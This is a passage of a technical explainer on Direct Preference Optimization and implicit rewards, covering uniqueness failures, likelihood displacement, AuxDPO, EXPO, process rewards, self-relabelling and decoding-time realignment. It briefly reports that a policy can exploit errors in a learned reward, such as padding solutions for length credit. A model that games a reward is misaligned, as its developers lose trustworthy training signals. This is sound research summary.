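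DPO is equivalent to training a reward model and then a policy only under certain conditions. If the reference gives every response some probability and the policy can take any form, every reward matches some policy's implicit reward up to the per-prompt constant, so log-ratios can represent any preferences that a scalar output can. For the two procedures to produce the same policy, raters must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons must determine the reward gap between every pair of responses, and every stage of training must reach its optimum.

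### Responses that no comparison covers

Suppose raters in the running example compare A with B many times but never see C. The data then establish that B's reward is 1 higher than A's. At β = 0.5, this makes B's ratio to the reference e² times A's. Nothing else affects the loss, so all three of these policies minimise it:

| Policy | A | B | C | Implicit reward of C minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
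| C unchanged from the reference | 0.261 | 0.689 | 0.050 | −0.51 |
| π* | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.00 |
| Nearly always C | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 3.26 |

The loss would be the same if C were gibberish, because its reward never enters the calculation.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, prove that the minimiser is not unique whenever at least one possible response can never appear in a comparison. Their proof turns one minimiser into another by scaling down the probabilities of the other responses by a common factor and giving the freed probability to the missing one. Only one of the minimisers has implicit rewards that rise one for one with the true reward, the slope of 1 from the previous section. The minimiser can also fail to be unique when raters see every response, for instance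 if they compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs. Real datasets contain only a few of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt, so the condition for uniqueness always fails in practice.

An explicit reward model fitted to the same comparisons has no information about C either, so the gap in the data isn't unique to DPO, but it affects the policy differently. In two-stage training, the reward model gives C some score, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. C would reach a probability of 0.99 only if the reward model scored it 3.26 higher than B. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit in the use of the reference model. But that constraint acts only through the log-ratios of responses in the dataset, and the last policy in the table has a KL divergence of 2.9 from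 the reference, compared with 1.1 for π*.

Researchers call this a problem of coverage. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs a limit on the factor by which any available policy can raise a response's probability above the reference's, according to *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025). In the example, the limit for C is 20. For a text with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, it is 10⁵⁰, which offers no practical protection.

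A further difficulty is that many public datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so the winner's recorded success rate is 100%, even if other raters would have been split. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-ratios grows, and reaches zero only when the rejected response has probability zero. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the minimiser in this case doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to be about 10²⁰ times what they were under the reference policy. In practice, models trained with DPO stay near their reference, but Hu and colleagues attribute this to implicit constraints and subtle regularisation effects in training rather than to the loss.

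### Testing the slope with mismatched responses

Hong and colleagues also looked for the problem in a DPO-trained model, using responses written for other prompts, which almost no rater would prefer. If implicit rewards tracked true rewards with slope 1, these responses should score far below the ordinary rejected responses, but they did not score substantially lower.

This is good evidence that the log-ratio is wrong for such text, though the true rewards are assumed rather than measured. It is weaker evidence about what the model itself writes. If the reference gives an irrelevant answer a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the model will never produce it, even if its log-ratio is off by 20. The error matters to someone who uses the log-ratio to score text the model didn't write.

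Their remedy is to fit a different preference model, in which the probability that people prefer y to every other possible response is

exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′))

where the sum is over all responses y′. This is an energy-based model with −r as its energy. Its probabilities describe people's choices, so they are not the probabilities with which a language model writes each response. Because every response is in the sum, the data determine every gap, and the best-fitting implicit reward is unique and has slope 1. The proof assumes that people would only ever rank a finite set of responses first.

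The sum is another partition function, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a handful of responses. Their loss, called energy preference alignment (EPA), is

−log { exp(r̂(y_w)) / [ exp(r̂(y_w)) + Σ exp(r̂(y)) ] }

where the last sum covers the rejected responses and some mismatched ones from other prompts. Without the mismatched responses and with one rejected response, this is the DPO loss. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.5, while the rejected one and two mismatched ones have −0.5. The DPO loss is 0.31 wherever the mismatched responses are. The EPA loss is 0.74, and it falls to 0.32 if training pushes them down to −5.

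Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the EPA loss and with the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with its own, the length-adjusted win rate was 19.2% with EPA and 17.4% with DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, EPA got 7.71 and DPO 7.55. With three rejected responses per prompt, EPA's win rate rose to 22.0%. When the only negatives were mismatched responses, it was 9.4%, little better than the 8.2% of the model before preference training.

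These gains don't establish that uniqueness helped. DPO's win rate rose to 22.3% when a constant margin was added to the rejected response's score, a larger gain than switching to EPA, even though no such theory supports the margin. EPA with the same margin reached 23.0%. EPA's theorem also requires examples drawn in proportion to how often people would rank them first, but the dataset supplies the response that GPT-4 judged best of four. EPA also uses more memory and computation than DPO.

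### Preferred answers that become less likely

The DPO loss on a pair of responses depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −40. If training moves the chosen response to −30 and the rejected one to −50, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen response is 88%. Moving them to −60 and −80 instead gives the same margin and the same loss, but makes the chosen response about 500 million times less likely than it was under the reference model.

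*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss steadily falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, so it doesn't require long texts or conflicting examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the most likely chosen and rejected responses both became much less likely, even on prompts held out from training.

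A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. In the running example, B beats A in most comparisons, but at β = 0.1, π* lowers B's probability from 0.25 to about 0.0002 because C is better still. A response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, and winning one comparison doesn't show that it does. A developer who sees the probabilities of preferred responses fall should therefore check what the model writes instead. The margin doesn't measure this, because the loss contains no term for responses outside the pair.

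### When the policy cannot express the true reward

More comparisons would solve the problem with C, but Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and exact optimisation. Their argument starts from the set of implicit rewards that the available policies can produce. If a network has fewer adjustable parameters than there are responses, this set doesn't include every possible reward, and it usually doesn't include the true one.

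They prove that DPO then picks the available implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(y,y′) KL( true preference between y and y′ ‖ preference implied by the log-ratios )

where n(y,y′) is the number of comparisons of y and y′ in the dataset. They describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of expressible ones. If the true reward is in the set, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade an error on one pair against an error on another, and the pairs with more comparisons count for more.

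Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy is θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising y₁'s implicit reward above y₃'s lowers y₂'s below y₃'s by the same amount.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. Raters prefer y₁ 73% of the time, and DPO matches that by setting βθ = 1. This makes y₁ more likely and y₂, the best response, less likely. Other datasets, from the same raters and the same true reward, lead to very different policies. At β = 1, they are:

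| Comparisons | θ | y₁, y₂, y₃ | Average reward | After KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Only y₁ with y₃ | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Only y₁ with y₂ | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| Only y₂ with y₃ | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Best θ for the KL-penalised objective | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

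Once comparisons of y₁ with y₃ are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other pairs, θ becomes positive and training favours y₁ over y₂.

Two-stage training with the same policy would avoid this problem if the reward model were accurate. A separate reward model can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1 whatever the counts are, as long as each pair has enough comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best θ, shown in the last row. The average reward can't fall below the reference's, because staying at the reference is always an option and has no penalty. When the network can't represent π*, reinforcement learning picks the available policy with the smallest KL divergence to π*, as in the bigram example, while DPO picks the one that best predicts the comparisons it was given.

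The failure is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response usually still gains relative to the rejected one. Here the order of y₁ and y₂ reverses. Poor coverage can't be the cause, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that Song's condition isn't sufficient, even if it is necessary.

The example has only one parameter for three responses, which is a severe restriction, whereas a language model with billions of parameters can often fit its training comparisons almost perfectly. Such a model still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and fitting one pair changes the probabilities of many other responses. The example shows that this coupling can do harm, but measuring how much takes experiments on real language models.

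### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response, so that the policy no longer has to account for the whole preference on its own. Without a restriction, the δ's could explain all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0

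after averaging over prompts. A reward that satisfies this equation would not move the policy in the first step of reinforcement learning from the reference. The δ's can therefore absorb only the part of the reward that this policy couldn't have acted on anyway, at least near the reference.

In the example, the condition comes down to δ(y₁) = δ(y₂). The true reward then splits up exactly:

(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

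The policy fits the first part, so βθ = −0.5, and the δ's fit the second. Because the fit is exact, the counts no longer affect the result. The derivation assumes the policy stays close to the reference, which is accurate when β is large. At β = 5, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.100, and the best value is about −0.111. At β = 1, it gives −0.5, and the best value is about −1.0, so θ moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

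For a real model, the method adds two numbers for each training pair and penalises violations of the condition within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly on an exam covering science, law and other subjects. Training on a general preference dataset raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on questions from the same exam raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They also measured how often each model gave the better of two responses a higher score, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. IPO, an older method, beat AuxDPO in one of them, although the paper's text describes AuxDPO as the best throughout.

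The advantage was especially large when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, as the theory predicts. But the δ's could also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

AuxDPO also changes what the log-ratio means. During training, the method predicts a rater's choice from β times the log-ratio plus δ, but afterwards it discards the δ's and keeps only the policy. The trained policy's log-ratio approximates the one that reinforcement learning would have produced with the same network. It is no longer a reward model by construction, because the δ's explained part of the raters' choices.

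### The case for dropping the implicit reward

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should give up the implicit reward. Their ideal policy matches people's preferences, so if 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the policy writes the first 73% of the time it writes either. They prove that DPO and a broad family of related losses can't preserve the reference policy on prompts where it is already ideal while improving it on others. This is because every implicit reward is zero when the policy equals the reference, so the predicted preference is 50%. Unless raters are evenly split, training can lower the loss by moving the policy away from the reference.

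Suppose one of two responses is preferred 73% of the time, and the reference policy already gives it 73% of the time. DPO raises that response's probability to 88% at β = 1 and to 99.998% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the policy keeps only the most preferred response. Hu and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the ideal probabilities of three responses were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DPO and IPO both ended up always giving the first response.

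The algebra is right, but these are properties of π* itself, so two-stage RLHF has them too. The KL-penalised objective uses the reference as a starting point to improve and does not account for the possibility that the reference is already good enough. Matching preferences is also a questionable ideal. *Direct Preference Optimization* opens with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants a model to repeat in half of its answers. The ideal is more attractive for stories or jokes, where tastes legitimately differ.

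Hu and colleagues raise a stronger objection, based on how people train these models in practice. The derivation of DPO assumes an unconstrained optimum, but developers stop training early and use weight decay, which discourages large parameters. With one comparison per prompt, those choices may be all that keeps the policy near the reference. If so, the link to the KL-penalised objective is hard to defend.

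Their alternative, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), doesn't start from that objective. One version minimises

log[ 1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) ] + λ KL(π_ref‖π)

averaged over the comparisons and prompts. The first term is smallest when the policy's own probabilities match the raters' preferences, and the second keeps it close to the reference. If the reference is already ideal, both terms are at their minimum and the policy stays where it is. A small λ gives the ideal policy and a large one gives the reference. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and film reviews, GPT-4 preferred EXPO's responses to the dataset's own more often than it preferred those of DPO or IPO.

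Although EXPO has no implicit reward of the usual kind, its first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π(y|x) as the score. When λ is close to zero, the log-probability would therefore recover people's preferences, and subtracting log π_ref would introduce an error. An analyst who knows only that developers trained a model "on preferences" can't tell whether to compute the log-probability or the log-ratio.

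### How well DPO works in practice

People still use DPO despite these objections. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* lists three attractions: DPO needs no separate reward model, it needs no reinforcement-learning loop, and it has a single loss that developers can differentiate directly. The lecture also describes the fierce debate that followed DPO's release. Gopalan and colleagues criticize DPO but credit it with making fast alignment possible for companies and open-source developers.

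In the original experiments, DPO did somewhat better than PPO at summarization. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. On dialogue, the PPO model used for comparison did no better than an untuned base model, so that result is weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO model. The trained models all had at most 6 billion parameters.

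Win rates measure whether people like the output, which is what most developers care about. But a policy can write better summaries while its implicit reward is badly wrong for text it never writes. The paper's experiment on film reviews comes closer to testing the equivalence, because a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 runs, DPO reached a higher reward at each KL divergence than PPO did, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. No policy can earn a higher reward than π* at the same divergence, so the PPO runs must have fallen short of the optimum. The experiment doesn't show how close DPO came to the optimum.

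Hu and colleagues cite several newer studies, from 2024 and 2025, suggesting that methods that learn from the current policy's own responses often do better than training on a fixed dataset. The example with the missing response suggests one reason. If a policy drifts towards C and developers then ask raters to compare its new responses, C appears in the data, and enough comparisons of C with B determine the gap between them, which the original dataset could not.

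## Testing and using the log-ratio as a score

Asking raters about new responses can fill gaps in a preference dataset, but people also want to score responses that no rater will see. The formulas don't determine those scores, which depend on how the network generalises from its training comparisons. Experiments can measure this generalisation, usually by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt, so the per-prompt constant and the scale of the reward don't affect it.

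### The gap to explicit reward models

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit reward models with DPO models trained on the same comparisons, starting from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. Across five such settings, the DPO models' implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

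One explanation was that a DPO model has a harder job, because it has to learn to write good responses while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no fast method is known for finding one in every network. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. The DPO model never generated a correct cycle, even for networks in its training set.

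The log-ratio explains how this is possible. Suppose the reference model writes a correct cycle with probability 10⁻¹², and training raises the log-ratio of every correct cycle to 5 above that of every incorrect one. The implicit reward then ranks every correct cycle above every incorrect one, but correct cycles are only about 150 times as likely as before, so the model will still almost never write one. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ in implicit reward while its probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). The need to generate correct responses therefore can't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

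### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues then worked out how one training step changes the score of a response that isn't in the training data. Their analysis assumes that training changes only the last layer of the network. Let h be the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for a text before that last layer. After a step on a pair in which raters chose y_w over y_l, the explicit score of a new response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by approximately

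η g ⟨ h(x′,y′), h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The words of y′ matter only through its representation. If the network represents "Sure, I agree" much like "Yes, that's right", then raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

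The implicit reward changes by approximately

η g β² { Σ ρ(y_w) ⟨h′, h_w⟩ − Σ ρ(y_l) ⟨h′, h_l⟩ }

Each sum runs over every pairing of a token in y′ with a token in the training response, and the h's represent the text before those tokens. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − p′ + s

Here p is the probability of the new response's token in the training response's context, p′ is the probability of the training token in the new response's context, and s is the dot product of the two next-token distributions.

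Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.45 each, and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. Then s is about 0.405. If both tokens are "Yes", ρ is 0.505. If one is "Yes" and the other is "Sure", ρ is −0.495. Raising the reward of a response that says "Yes" tends to lower the reward of one that says "Sure", because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other at the same position.

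Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long, an implicit reward model has an accuracy of 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, with a tie counted as half, however good its representations are. The normalising sum cancels from the DPO loss, so each step changes only the output weights of the two tokens in the training pair. Two unseen tokens therefore keep exactly the ratio they had under the reference model, and their implicit rewards stay equal. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

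A test of this on full sentences used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Four responses that agree were marked as preferred over four that disagree. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit rewards had an accuracy of about 0.02, averaged over four small models, which means they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Eight fixed sentences are an extreme training set, so the size of the failure doesn't carry over to ordinary preference data.

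They got a more realistic estimate by training six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For one test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 0.665 | 0.602 |
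| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to use an implicit reward. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would have found the two kinds of model equally good, but on another mathematics benchmark the implicit reward was barely better than guessing. The last row is a tie because neither score works. In the third row the implicit reward is clearly better, which the theory doesn't predict and Razin and colleagues leave for future work. They also found no difference in accuracy on held-out mathematics but a large one on held-out chat, whereas Lin and colleagues found the two equally accurate on held-out data. The models and training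 settings differ, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

Two other explanations for the gap failed when tested. Training explicit models on the representations of every intermediate token did not remove it, and neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward.

Despite these weaknesses, people use the log-ratio as a score because, unlike an explicit reward model's score, it is a sum of per-token terms and is computed from a policy that can also generate text.

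### Process rewards from outcome labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one usually requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd gets these labels by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many end in a correct answer. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires generating 80 continuations.

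In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid labelling individual steps. They train a log-ratio on whole solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect, and then compute it on unfinished ones. They prove that β times the log-ratio of the text so far is the soft value of the unfinished solution, computed from the implicit reward r̂ of each possible finished solution. A step's score is the change in this value over that step.

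This is true of any two language models, so it guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's scores for finished solutions, but not that either set of scores is correct.

At a small β, the soft value is close to the highest r̂ that the solution could still reach. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, if correct solutions had an implicit reward 1 higher than incorrect ones, a step that cut the chance of success from 90% to 10% would lower the soft value by only 0.11. The score would mostly reflect whether a correct solution was still possible.

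They trained the score on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and tested it by best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions, the score rates every step, and the program picks the solution whose lowest step score is highest. With 64 solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained with the DPO loss raised accuracy from 44.6% to 57.0%. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% over three generating models and three values of N, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd. Developing that version of Math-Shepherd took about 38 times as much computation as developing one of the variants of their score that needed less computation. Adding step labels to the training didn't help.

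The model trained with the DPO loss scored solutions best, but its own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. The variant trained with KTO was the only one that improved as a solver, and it was the worst scorer. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, a policy's log-ratio can rank solutions well even when the policy seldom writes good ones.

Best-of-N compares solutions to one problem, so a missing per-prompt constant and an unknown β don't affect the ranking. Potential shaping wouldn't affect it either if the program ranked solutions by their total score, because shaping leaves the totals in the same order. But it can affect a ranking by lowest step score, because it moves credit between steps and can change which step is lowest.

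Treating the score as a probability of being correct is riskier. Cross-entropy, one of the losses that Yuan and colleagues tried, trains σ(r̂) to be near 1 for correct solutions and near 0 for incorrect ones. But the policy's total probability for correct solutions can't exceed one, so if the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average r̂ of its correct solutions is at most β log 2. At β = 0.05 that is about 0.035, and σ(0.035) is only 0.509. Particular solutions in the training set can exceed this limit because their probabilities are so small that training can raise them enormously. The limit still holds on average for fresh correct solutions from the reference model, so a threshold chosen on the training solutions can fail on new ones.

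Dropping the reference model did little harm in these experiments. Yuan and colleagues got an average of about 50% without it, compared with 45.8% when they used the log-probability of the untrained Llama model as the score. Dropping the reference model adds β log π_ref to the score. This term matters less when the candidate solutions are about equally likely under the reference, or when training has made their log-ratios differ by more than their reference log-probabilities do, but neither condition is guaranteed in other settings.

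### Finding the wrong step

Choosing the best of several solutions doesn't require identifying where the others go wrong, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities. With Qwen3-8B as the base, implicit rewards trained with the DPO and cross-entropy losses both averaged 46.7% in best-of-N selection, close to the explicit model's 47.3%. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a solution, they scored 42.4 and 42.2, and the explicit model scored 45.3. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the ProcessBench scores were 27.8 and 25.4 for the implicit rewards and 38.2 for the explicit model.

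Gao and colleagues attribute this to training that constrains only the total for a whole solution, so that many divisions among the tokens fit equally well. The two-token tree from earlier shows how. At β = 1, suppose the training data contain only comparisons of "ac" with "bc", which determine that the gap between their totals is 2. Both of these policies fit:

| Token | Log-ratio under π* | Log-ratio under another policy |
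|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0.479 | 0.566 |
| c, after a | 0.566 | 0 |
| b, first | −0.954 | −1.434 |
| c, after b | 0 | 0 |

The other policy gives c no credit after a, although c is the token that earns the reward. A comparison involving "ad" would rule out this policy. Totals for every possible response would determine the policy, and therefore every token's log-ratio. A real dataset has a handful of solutions per problem, so how the total is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises.

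The proposed remedy, IPVRM, trains the score on partial solutions directly. At each point in a solution, training raises the average log-ratio per token so far if the solution ended correctly and lowers it if it didn't. A correct step in a failed solution gets a low label, but over many solutions the labels reflect how often a continuation from that point succeeds. IPVRM raised the ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1 with the small model and from 42.2 to 45.6 with the larger one. Giving more weight to early parts of a solution helped find errors, while favoring late parts helped choose between finished solutions.

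IPVRM's score is still a log-ratio of two language models, but Gao and colleagues explicitly change what the ratio represents, so it no longer estimates the reward in the KL-penalised objective. The new target depends on the model that generates the continuations, so they retrain the score as that model changes.

### Token rewards during reinforcement learning

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the token log-ratios as extra rewards while training a separate policy. In each round of their method, PRIME, the policy writes four solutions per problem and a checker marks them. A second language model, the implicit reward model, learns from those marks, and PRIME adds its token log-ratios to the checker's reward. Cui and colleagues found it essential to update the reward model in every round, which makes its errors harder for the policy to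 exploit.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on the checker alone. In retests by Gao and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, PRIME beat GRPO with the checker's reward by only 0.7 and 0.9 points on two Qwen models and lost by 0.3 and 0.6 points on two Llama models.

PRIME tolerates a missing per-prompt constant because it compares each solution only with others to the same problem. It also tolerates potential shaping to the extent that shaping leaves the order of complete solutions unchanged. But a constant error per token adds up to more in longer solutions. PRIME's own baseline has this effect because it subtracts the average token reward of the other solutions from every token's reward. If that average is −0.001, a solution with 1,000 extra tokens gains 1 unit of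 reward, as much as for a correct answer.

PRIME trains its policy without a KL penalty, so the policy's log-ratio has no β. The scores come from the second model, whose loss includes a β of 0.05. A reward recovered from a PRIME run should therefore come from that model.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to agents, treating each action as a step, and fits the log-ratio to pairs of whole trajectories. The reference is the policy from the previous update. The scores only have to rank actions within one update, so it doesn't matter that changing the reference this often makes them hard to compare across training.

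### Relabelling a model's own responses

A model trained with DPO can also rate responses for another round of DPO. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DICE. The model generates 16 responses to each prompt. DICE computes their implicit rewards, labels the response with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and trains on these pairs with the current model as the new reference.

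If the first round reached π* exactly, a second round trained on labels from its implicit reward would add no information about what people want. With labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, the second round would have the same effect as halving β. Always labelling the higher-scoring response as the winner pushes the policy further in the same direction. Any benefit must come from the first round having stopped short of the best trade-off, or from the log-ratio generalising well to responses that the original data didn't cover.

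After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for a model based on Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for one based on Llama 3 8B. More training on the original comparisons raised the Llama model's win rate to only 22.5% at best, and two rounds of it made the Mistral model worse than at the start.

The method depends heavily on a correction for length. Before the correction, preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a small amount from the implicit reward for each character, chosen to bring the average length difference close to zero. For the Mistral model, one round gave a win rate of 18.9% with the correction and 13.3% without it. Chen and colleagues also mix in some of the original comparisons to limit the effect of errors in the implicit reward.

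Relabelling only ranks responses to the same prompt, so a missing constant and an unknown scale don't affect it. An error that correlates with a feature of the text, such as length, is much more harmful, because each round trains the model towards that feature and the trained model then labels the data for the next round. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

An implicit reward can be better than an explicit one for labeling a model's own responses. On 500 pairs of these responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran a similar procedure with a 2-billion-parameter model. Their win rate after two rounds was 13.9% with labels from an explicit model and 11.1%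 with implicit labels.

The difference may come from the prompts. DICE reuses prompts from the original preference data, whereas Lin and colleagues used a new set. They also don't describe a length correction like the one that mattered so much in DICE. No experiment has separated these explanations.

### Changing the strength of training afterwards

The exponent on the log-ratio can also change without more training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from π* at one value of β and ask what training at β/λ would have produced. Substituting the implicit reward into the formula for π* gives

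π_ref(y|x) [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^λ / (sum over all responses)

The original Z(x) is raised to the power λ in every term, so it cancels. In the running example, π* at β = 0.5 makes A, B and C about 0.19, 1.40 and 10.3 times as likely as the reference does. Squaring these factors, multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.004, 0.084 and 0.912, which is the target policy at β = 0.25. Taking square roots instead gives the target policy at β = 1.

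This adjustment doesn't require knowing β, Z or the reward. In Tan and Hong's idealised case, stopping training early does no harm, because it only changes the β from which the adjustment starts. But the adjustment does require the exponential form to be right. If the developers used a forward KL or chi-squared penalty, the result is generally not the policy they would have got at another penalty strength. The reference must also be right, because any error in it enters the log-ratio and is multiplied by λ.

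A language model has to apply the formula one token at a time. Liu and colleagues combine the two models' scores for each next token, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference, and then apply a softmax. This method is an approximation because, like lowering the temperature token by token, it doesn't recalculate the soft values. In the two-token tree with λ = 2, the method gives the first token a probability of 0.946 instead of the correct 0.965.

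Liu and colleagues report that the adjusted models behaved very similarly to models retrained at the new strength. Generating text takes twice the time and memory because both models must run, so they suggest using the method to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. Large values of λ are less reliable. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its text was starting to become incoherent.

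### Moving a log-ratio to another model

A log-ratio can be used to adjust a model other than the reference it was computed from. Emulated fine-tuning, introduced in 2023, multiplies a large model's probabilities by the ratio of a small trained model's probabilities to those of its reference. If the small model is at its exact optimum, the product is what the same reward and β would have produced in the large model.

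Suppose the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying them by 0.19, 1.40 and 10.3 and rescaling gives about 0.015, 0.150 and 0.834. Training the large model at β = 0.5 with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives the same policy. Developers can therefore train a small model and apply the change to a larger one, a method called weak-to-strong transfer.

The per-prompt constant cancels here too, since the result is rescaled for each prompt. The transfer can fail, though, for lack of information about responses that the small model rarely writes. The small model's training may never have sampled a sophisticated proof that the large model writes often, so its log-ratio for that proof depends on generalisation. The experiments by Razin and colleagues show that unfamiliar wording alone can reverse the ranking of responses. Both models also need the same tokenizer if the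 program combines them at every token.

*D^2-OPD* (2026) describes Direct-OPD, a method that trains this kind of transfer into a model. The token reward is the log-ratio between a teacher model and the teacher's reference, and a KL penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. The student learns the change that training made to the teacher without having to imitate the rest of the teacher's behaviour.

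### Distillation as KL-penalised training

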